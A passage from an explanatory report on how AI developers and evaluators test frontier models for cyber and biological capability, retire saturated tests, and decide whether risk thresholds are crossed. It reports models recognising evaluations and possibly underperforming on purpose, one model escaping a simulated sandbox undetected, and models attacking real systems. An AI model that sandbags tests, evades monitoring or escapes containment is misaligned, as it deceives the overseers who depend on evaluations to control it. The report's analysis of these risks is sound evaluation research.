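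An easy target can inflate a result even when a model follows the rules. On AISI's early, undefended ranges, a model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say for sure whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

### Tests retired in 2026

A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between models. OpenAI stopped using several tests in 2026, though saturation was the main reason for only three of them.

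| Test | What it measured | Why OpenAI stopped using it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal capture-the-flag puzzles | Finding and exploiting flaws | Saturated |
| CVE-Bench | Attacking web applications consistently | Saturated |
| Monorepo-Bench | Making changes to OpenAI's own code | Close to saturation |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in public software | Models had seen some solutions, and many remaining problems had faulty tests |
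| OPQA | Solving obstacles from OpenAI's research | Some questions had no solution under the test conditions |
| VulnLMP | Cyber ability | OpenAI preferred newer automated tests and expert-led trials |
| Protein binding | Biological design | A leaked hint, among other limitations |
| DNA sequence design | Biological design | Another model's predictions served as the answer key |

The tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may be the next to saturate. A saturated test can still be useful for weaker models, such as open-weight models several months behind the frontier.

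When a developer replaces a test, new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. In February, OpenAI used three automated tests to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex was High, and none of them was among the six it used for Astra in September. Readers therefore can't use OpenAI's own results to measure how much cyber ability increased in those seven months. Irregular's tests cover the whole period but allow only a rough comparison.

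A developer can connect an old test to a new one by running several of the same models on both, preferably models of very different ability. A single model's scores, such as 90% on the old test and 40% on the new one, don't show how many points on the new test correspond to ten points on the old one. Some of the older models may no longer be available.

A new test also needs a new indicative threshold, and the basis for one can be weak at first, as with OpenAI's biological design tests. Tests can also change without being renamed. For example, OpenAI slightly changed how it scored ExploitBench between the system cards for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, which raised scores a little.

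### Models that recognise a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which AISI published in December 2026, reports that several of the properties that let evaluators tell what models are doing are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

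Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models.

The 96% figure measures how often Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested, not how often this changed its behavior. Anthropic has looked for signs of such changes in the model's internal activity. In 43% of its audit transcripts, an automated judge found that Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of the change.

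Two experiments suggest that a model's guess about what a test measures affects its behaviour more than knowing that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI-tested models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in ordinary use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured substantially raised its success rate if the description was right and lowered it if the description was wrong. In the second experiment, peralice added a line to a coding task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of taking shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. That result comes from a single task, and peralice calls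 it very tentative.

These experiments measured conduct, which a model can improve or worsen by choice. On a dangerous-capability test, a model can deliberately score below its ability, but it can't score above it without cheating, because it can't exploit a flaw that it doesn't know how to exploit. If a model recognizes that it is being tested, a low score can therefore be much weaker evidence of its ability, but a high score earned without cheating is little affected.

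A rough calculation shows how much less reassuring a low score is if a dangerous model might recognise the test and hold back. In this example, an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would score low 10% of the time because of bad luck or poor elicitation, and a safe model would do so 90% of the time. A low score then reduces the chance that the model is dangerous to just under 3%. If there is also a 30% chance that a dangerous model would recognise the test and hold back, the same score reduces it only to about 9%. The 30% is invented, and nobody has a reliable figure.

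Reading a model's reasoning is becoming less useful as a partial check. AISI found that Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about six minutes. In AISI's long cyber runs on Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing. If a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, that is no longer good evidence that it hasn't noticed.

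Models can also be wrong about whether they are being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's July 2026 incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people. They found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even if the model appeared to think nothing was real.

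### What a run of failures can rule out

Even a perfectly designed test can miss an ability if it is too small. If a model succeeds at each of n independent tasks with probability p, it will fail all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate still compatible with a complete run of failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability equal to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

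| Failures, with no successes | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Astra solved none of Irregular's seven Elite challenges, but its true success rate on challenges like those could be as high as 35%. None of the 12 biologists who worked with Mythos Preview wrote a complete protocol, but the true success rate for biologists working with it could be as high as 22%.

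An attacker who can keep trying needs a much lower success rate than that. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 16 attempts at a scenario in OpenAI's cyber range 85% of the time, and most evaluators would record that it couldn't do the task. An attacker with 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The formula works only if the tasks are a fair sample of the ones that matter. Running seven tasks a hundred times each would give very good information about those seven but little about any others. The formula also accounts only for luck, so if a model had poor tools or was deliberately underperforming, 300 failures would be very weak evidence that it lacked the ability.

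### A checklist for reading a system card

- Check which version of the model the evaluators tested, and when. Look for a helpful-only version in the biological tests, since refusals can hide knowledge.
- Find the token and time limits, and see whether scores were still rising when the model reached them. If they were, treat a failure as provisional.
- Compare the model's tools and internet access with those of the attacker in the threat model.
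- Count the tasks as well as the attempts. For a result of zero, work out the highest success rate that the formula above still allows.
- Find out whether the answers were public before the model's training data ended. A fresh set of questions is worth more than a higher score on an old one.
- Look for evidence that someone read the transcripts and removed successes that came from hints or shortcuts.
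- Check what each percentage is a percentage of. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the runs that it attempted. It refused 64% of runs across the whole test, so if it refused equally often in that sandbox, the figure for all runs there would be about 16%.
- Compare the tests and scoring rules with those in the previous card, and read the change log. OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a medical test, 19 days after publishing them because of a configuration error.
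- See whether the developer measured how test recognition changed the model's results, as well as how often it happened.
- Check which outsiders tested the model, what access they had and who controlled the final wording. Anthropic could review and suggest edits to METR's summary for Mythos 5.2, though METR approved the final text. It didn't give Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release at all, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

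## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

Test results can support three conclusions: the model is below the capability threshold, it has crossed the threshold, or the developer can't rule out that it has. In several of the most important decisions since 2025, developers couldn't rule it out and added stronger safeguards without proof that the model needed them.

### What each verdict means

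| Verdict | What the evidence supports | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | The model very probably lacks the ability, even with good tools and no refusals | Keeps its existing safeguards | Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and weapons, early 2025 |
| Not ruled out | The model may or may not have the ability | Acts as though it does | Anthropic on Claude Opus 4 and weapons, May 2025 |
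| Shown to be met | The model has the ability | Applies the stronger safeguards and tests for the next threshold | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra and Critical cyber ability, September 2026 |

"Not ruled out" became a common finding because current models pass most of the quick tests that evaluators once used to rule out a danger, and a laboratory trial takes months. Anthropic anticipated this in a footnote to its May 2025 policy. It wrote that, for a substantial period, it might be unable to rule out the risk even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

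Under that policy, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to upgrade its safeguards and run a second assessment to check that the model didn't need the next tier as well. If the safeguards weren't ready, it could use interim measures, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for one subject. If those weren't enough, it had to withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It also couldn't train an equally capable model until its security met the higher standard.

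### Claude Opus 4

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model that Anthropic deployed with its ASL-3 protections against non-state attackers. All of Anthropic's earlier models had ASL-2 protections, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and guarding their weights against opportunistic theft.

Anthropic announced that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the stronger protections. It applied them because its policy extended them to any model not yet shown to be far enough below a threshold.

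Anthropic could act on this doubt without a long delay because it had started preparing early. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Sonnet 3.7 didn't require ASL-3 protections, but the company began preparing them because it thought its next models were increasingly likely to need them. A developer that starts building classifiers only after it fails to rule out a danger must hold the model back or release it with weak protection.

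The announcement's wording confused some readers. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had. The commenter wondered whether this meant Anthropic hadn't technically broken an earlier commitment.

The safeguards are the same in both cases, so users are equally well protected. But a precautionary verdict gives outsiders very little information about the model. Anthropic might have put the chance that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold at 5% or at 60%. A developer could publish a rough probability with each such verdict, which would also show whether that probability was rising from one model to the next.

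### When the tests disagree

Evaluators distinguish rule-out tests, in which a low score is strong evidence of safety, from rule-in tests, in which a high score is strong evidence of danger. When tests disagree, the verdict depends on how the developer combines them. Suppose a developer runs three tests, and each is independently wrong 10% of the time. If one positive result is enough to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, the developer will wrongly flag about 27% of the models below it, compared with 0.1% if all three results must be positive.

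| Rule for treating a model as dangerous | Safe models flagged | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one test is high | 27% | 0.1% |
| At least two tests are high | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three tests are high | 0.1% | 27% |

In practice, errors are correlated. If evaluators give a model poor tools, or the model deliberately underperforms, all three scores may be too low at once, and even the most cautious rule would miss far more than 0.1% of dangerous models.

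OpenAI has combined its test results in different ways. In its cyber tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, a poor result on any one of three tests could rule out High, as the bottom row of the table shows. In biology, it treated Astra as High after the model passed three of four thresholds. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results and recommends what to do, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The group also approves OpenAI's threat models, as METR notes in its comparison of frameworks. In August 2026, OpenAI needed only a few days of test results, along with expert assessments, to conclude that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra.

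Anthropic's 2025 policy was stricter about conflicting results. To keep a model under the existing safeguards, the company had to make a compelling case that it had identified the main threat models, produce strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and show that attackers with realistic resources couldn't get much better performance from it. It also had to forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next full round of testing. One unexplained high score could undermine the whole case. Failing to rule out the danger was enough to trigger stronger safeguards, even without a test confirming it.

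In 2026 Anthropic replaced this procedure with an overall judgement of risk based on a model's abilities, the likely attackers and the safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model it judged this way. The model's abilities had improved faster than the earlier trend, which could have meant that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic attributed the gains to other causes and concluded, "with less confidence than for any prior model", that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for automated research.

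Under a strict rule-out test, that much doubt might have been enough to trigger stronger safeguards. An overall judgement can consider evidence that a fixed rule would ignore, including good reasons to distrust a high score, but it also makes it easier for a company to explain away a result it doesn't like.

### Google's alert thresholds

Google tries to act before the evidence becomes ambiguous. It sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level. This threshold should warn the company if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The distance between the two is the safety buffer.

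The right size for this buffer depends on how fast models improve. Suppose the critical level were a time horizon of 40 hours, horizons doubled every four months, and Google ran a full assessment every six months. Horizons would grow by a factor of about 2.8 (2^1.5) between assessments, so the alert threshold should be no higher than about 14 hours. If horizons doubled every two months, they would grow eightfold, and the alert threshold could be no higher than 5 hours. Google therefore allows for more frequent tests or a different alert threshold if progress makes the buffer too small.

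When a model reaches an alert threshold, internal and external experts, as needed, assess how close it is to the critical level. Google also draws up a response plan, which usually involves stronger safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan can instead include changing the alert threshold.

Changing an alert threshold is reasonable when a test turns out to be easier than the dangerous task it stands for, but it also lets Google respond to an alert by making the next one harder to trigger. The framework has no formula for conflicting results, and Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. Google could reduce the potential for abuse by publishing every threshold change and the score that prompted it.

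### A threshold that Anthropic can meet by expecting to

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can apply before the company has a dangerous model. It applies if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also applies if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, and AI is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

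This threshold also matters for cyber and biological risk. Anthropic warns that faster AI research could make all the other dangers in its policy develop very quickly. Evaluators would then have less time between a model that is safely below a threshold and one that is above it.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one, which is much harder than doubling researchers' output. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9). If computing power only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient that year, which normally takes three years.

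Researchers would have to speed up by even more than that, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would initially take a four- to ninefold increase in the speed of research labour, and perhaps tenfold by now, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. The rough agreement between the two figures isn't strong confirmation, because Cotra's estimate relies on a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter about equally.

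### METR's estimate of the speed-up

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, based on unusually good access to the company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing around fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

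| Measure of the speed-up | Estimate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's general index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which would easily satisfy the requirement that AI be plausibly responsible for much of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Lorica cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

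The main estimate is slightly below 2 and the interval extends well to either side, so the odds that Anthropic had *observed* a doubling are roughly even. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

Early in November, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day before the amendment, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out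 that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Forecasting gives a developer time to prepare, which is a large advantage when a security upgrade takes many months. Outsiders can't check an unpublished forecast, but if Anthropic published the rate it expects and the date by which it expects to see it, they could later judge whether the forecast was sound.

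Anthropic's planned safeguards at this threshold mostly concern its own research. It intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems. It also plans to run ambitious projects to improve security and publish risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. It recommends that the whole industry adopt insider controls that would bind even a developer's chief executive, but it doesn't promise to adopt them alone.

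### What the August report left out

Three months earlier, Anthropic had said publicly that it was below this threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report stated that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production software and that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

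Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

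METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's criticism is persuasive because the policy in force since July included expected progress. A company with an indicator at 1.97 and better models in development would need a good reason not to expect it to reach 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high might have been such a reason, but readers of the public report couldn't assess it. The claim "not yet by a factor of 2" may have been literally true, but it obscured how close the decision was.

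METR (2026) had raised a similar problem in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report, including METR's own tests. It didn't think the report's own evidence showed this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. An outside reviewer who checks only whether the verdict is right would miss this weakness, and the same method could produce a wrong verdict for the next model.

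### The cost of each mistake

If a developer treats a safe model as dangerous, it mostly harms legitimate users. Suppose biologists send a model 100,000 requests a day, ten of which are dangerous, and a classifier blocks 1% of the harmless ones. The classifier will block about 1,000 legitimate requests a day to stop at most ten dangerous ones. If the developer treats a dangerous model as safe, attackers can use it with few safeguards to stop them.

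A developer can compare these costs even when it is unsure about the model. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, M the harm that stronger safeguards would prevent if it is, and F the cost of those safeguards if it isn't. The safeguards are worth adding when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add the safeguards whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%. In the earlier example, the model that scored low on a test had just under a 3% chance of being dangerous if it couldn't have held back on purpose, and about a 9% chance if it might have. The developer could reasonably rely on its existing safeguards in the first case but not in the second, even though the score is the same.

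Nobody knows M precisely, but a miss in biology probably does more harm, relative to a false alarm, than a miss in cyber. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic justified strict protections on weapons capabilities partly by saying there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve as well. In cyber, the same ability helps defenders find and fix flaws, and Anthropic suggested then that this might make stricter safeguards unnecessary. A false alarm that keeps a strong model from security teams can therefore leave systems easier to attack.

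Developers can reduce the harm from false alarms by exempting vetted users, as Anthropic does with its biological classifiers. This lowers the probability of danger at which safeguards become worthwhile. If exemptions halve F in the example above, the cut-off falls from about 5% to 2.4%.

Even when a developer correctly decides that a model has crossed a threshold, the safeguards can fail. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August report disclosed a gap in its classifiers that the company had not noticed for eleven months, and Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Developers therefore need to test their safeguards after the decision as carefully as they tested the model before it.

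### Who should decide

Each developer currently makes the final decision about whether its own models have crossed a threshold. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was far enough below a threshold, and told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before a release went ahead. The people who decide know the model best, but they work for a company that loses money when it delays a release.

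Internal overseers can bring in outsiders but don't always do so. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had the power to request an external review of the August risk report but hadn't used it. He thought it should at least request one next time.

Outside evaluators gained much better access to Anthropic's information in the autumn of 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR's research assessment two weeks later drew on interviews and a wide range of internal data, although METR still didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models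 for the work.

An outside assessor may see evidence that it isn't allowed to publish. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and state whether its findings depended on redacted evidence. Readers therefore know that METR had stronger reasons for its conclusions than it could publish, but they can't check those reasons themselves.

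In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them an acceptable trade-off for getting the assessment, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full report. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is a good reason to keep research methods from rivals, especially if faster progress is itself the danger, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a regulator bound to confidentiality. A regulator with the full evidence could decide whether the threshold has been crossed, or at least confirm that the published verdict follows from what the company knows.

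The decision would still require judgement. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

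## Why a crossing is noticed later or earlier than expected

METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July 2026 models had already crossed the company's threshold for automated research, but Anthropic did not announce a crossing until November. Disputes like this are hard to settle because the same crossing can be dated in several ways.

### Four dates for one crossing

A threshold crossing can be dated by when the model gains the ability, when a test shows it, when the developer announces it, or when effects appear in the world. The last column of the table applies these dates to GPT-6 Astra's Critical cyber rating.

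| Date | What delays it | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the ability | The pace of training | Unknown, possibly by early August 2026 |
| A test shows it | Poor tools, small budgets, saturated tests, and the wait for the next round of testing | Early August for a possible crossing, later that month for a confirmed one |
| The developer announces it | Further tests, internal review, work on safeguards, and release plans | 7 August for a possible crossing, 1 September for a confirmed one |
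| Effects appear in the world | Restricted access, safeguards, and the time attackers take to adopt new tools | Not known |

Nobody can directly observe when a model gains an ability, but a developer could narrow down the time by running its current tests on versions of the model saved earlier in training.

OpenAI announced Astra's possible crossing the day after it reached that conclusion, which it based on tests run over the previous few days. It took another 25 days to decide that Astra had reached Critical. Developers often hold their results until they release the model and its system card, and their own staff may be using the model in the meantime.

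A model can also do harm before its developer understands what it can do. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the July break-in at Hugging Face showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of the company's models. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of these models, OpenAI's included, got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. An evaluator who tests only for sophisticated attacks could overlook a model that does harm with a leaked password.

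### How the delays add up

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model's ability doubles every four months, but the evaluator's tests measure only half of it because the model has poor tools or too small a budget. When the model reaches the dangerous level, it scores at half that level. Its ability must double again before the tests show the crossing, which takes four months. If the evaluator tests every three months, waiting for the next round adds an average of 1.5 months. Publication takes another month, so the announcement comes, on average, 6.5 months after the crossing.

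An alert threshold set at a quarter of the dangerous level makes up for this lost time. The model passes the threshold two doublings, or eight months, before it reaches the dangerous level. After the same 6.5-month delay, the developer announces the alert 1.5 months before the model reaches that level. But if the model passes the threshold just after a round of testing, the evaluator waits the full three months for the next round, and the announcement gives no warning because it comes on the day the model reaches the dangerous level.

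The warning also depends on how fast models improve.

| Doubling time | Announcement without an alert threshold | Announcement with an alert threshold at a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 10.5 months after the crossing | 5.5 months before |
| 4.7 months | 7.2 months after | 2.2 months before |
| 4 months | 6.5 months after | 1.5 months before |
| 2 months | 4.5 months after | 0.5 months after |

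Faster progress shortens the delay caused by weak tests, but not the wait for the next round of testing or the month it takes to publish results. It also shortens the time between reaching the alert threshold and reaching the dangerous level. At a doubling time of 2.5 months, the alert threshold no longer gives any advance warning.

Two of these doubling times are AISI's estimates for cyber tasks. AISI estimated eight months in November 2025, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and 4.7 months the following February. A developer that designed this alert threshold in November would have expected 5.5 months' notice, but would get 2.2 months on the February estimate.

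In this example, eliciting all of the model's ability in tests would save four months, compared with one month for publishing immediately. If the tests elicited only a quarter of the ability, the developer would announce the alert 2.5 months after the crossing.

A test can also lead a developer to announce a crossing too early. If the test is easier than the dangerous task and makes the model look twice as capable as it is, the announcement will come 1.5 months early, even without an alert threshold.

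### From forecast to designation

OpenAI predicted its first crossing of the High cyber threshold. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's models improved on capture-the-flag puzzles from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI rated the latter model below High in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) but expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future", and it repeated the forecast a month later in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025).

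| Date | Model | OpenAI's position on cyber |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Below High; 27% on the puzzles |
| 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High; 76% on the puzzles; expects a crossing soon |
| 10 December 2025 | Upcoming models | Plans as though each new model could reach High |
| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High; repeats the forecast |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treats the model as High, as a precaution |
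| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Can't rule out Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical |

The first forecast came eleven weeks before OpenAI treated a model as High. It was a good forecast, but it would have been hard to prove wrong because "the near future" has no end date. News reports also disagreed about how confident OpenAI was. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) described a High rating as likely, while Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* said only that some upcoming systems might reach it. OpenAI could have prevented this confusion by giving a probability and a date.

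February 2026 may also be the wrong date for the crossing. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'", but the rating was only a precaution. The crossing might have come earlier, because the December model was only three percentage points behind on OpenAI's test of consistency, or later, because GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's longer attack scenarios.

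The rise in puzzle scores came partly from a feature called compaction, which lets a model keep working after filling its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. OpenAI let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to ten context windows in its tests. On OpenAI's cyber range, the model passed all four scenarios that GPT-5 had failed.

Irregular tested the same model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that month and saw no improvement over GPT-5. The new model solved none of Irregular's six hard challenges and nine of the 17 medium ones, while GPT-5 had solved one hard and 11 medium. Irregular had tools for using compaction but not enough time to experiment with them, and OpenAI acknowledged that full use of the feature might have raised the scores. The two companies also used different challenges, so compaction may not explain the whole disagreement. Still, anyone relying on Irregular's results alone would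 have concluded that cyber ability had stalled, less than three months before OpenAI treated a model as High.

Forecasts of software ability over the same period also underestimated progress. METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and projected that further development was unlikely to raise it to 20 hours within six months. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon would have reached about 7.6 hours by then. But in May 2026, an early version of Mythos Preview passed 16 hours, the longest horizon METR could reliably measure.

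### Seven months ahead of the trend

Mythos Preview's cyber ability also arrived early. Epoch AI estimated that it was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, which would have predicted a model this strong in November 2026 rather than April. The 90% interval for the lead is 3 to 13 months, which puts the predicted date between July 2026 and May 2027.

This lead was hard to see at first, partly because some evaluators had tested the weaker early version. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were also nearly saturated, so the stronger version could not score much higher. The gap became clear after researchers released harder tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

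Saturation can be hard to recognise because a test's real maximum may be well below 100%. ExploitGym estimated that only 60–70% of its flaws could be fully exploited in the default setup, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. A model that scored 60% would be close to that maximum, even though it would appear to have much more room to improve.

When two models pass every run of a test, an evaluator who records only pass rates will miss differences in their speed and cost. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra both solved AISI's Zero Energy range in every completed run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

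Harder tests also take time to build. AISI began work on its harder ranges after Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April. It published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, three months after OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical.

A sudden jump like Mythos Preview's can make an alert threshold useless. If ability doubles every four months, a model seven months ahead of the trend is about 3.4 times as capable as expected. Suppose the previous model was just below the alert threshold, at a quarter of the dangerous level, and the new one arrives three months later. Normal progress would bring it to about 42% of the dangerous level, but the jump would take it to about 140%. The developer would find out from a single round of testing that the model had passed both the alert threshold and the dangerous level.

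### Biology forecasts that missed in both directions

In biology, models reached an important test score years earlier than experts expected. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records, asking when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a virology troubleshooting test. The median answer was after 2030.

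The researchers then worked with SecureBio to compare models with real teams, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025, more than five years before the median forecast. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study, adds that models had probably met another of the study's milestones, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, later reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models had achieved expert-level results on the virology test.

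The experts' median estimate of the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3% a year. They expected this to rise to 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team.

A later survey found the opposite error. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the eight-week laboratory trial described earlier, in which novices attempted three core tasks.

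| Who made the forecast | Novices with only the internet who finish | Novices who also have AI models who finish |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with strong records | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

These figures are medians. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The survey included only 17 virologists, so their poor result could also be due to chance.

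Together the two studies suggest that experts underestimated how soon models would answer difficult questions but overestimated how much those answers would help someone do laboratory work. An indicative threshold based on questions could therefore signal a crossing long before novices can do that work. OpenAI announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching High in biology, and by August it was treating GPT-5 as High, before the laboratory trial had finished.

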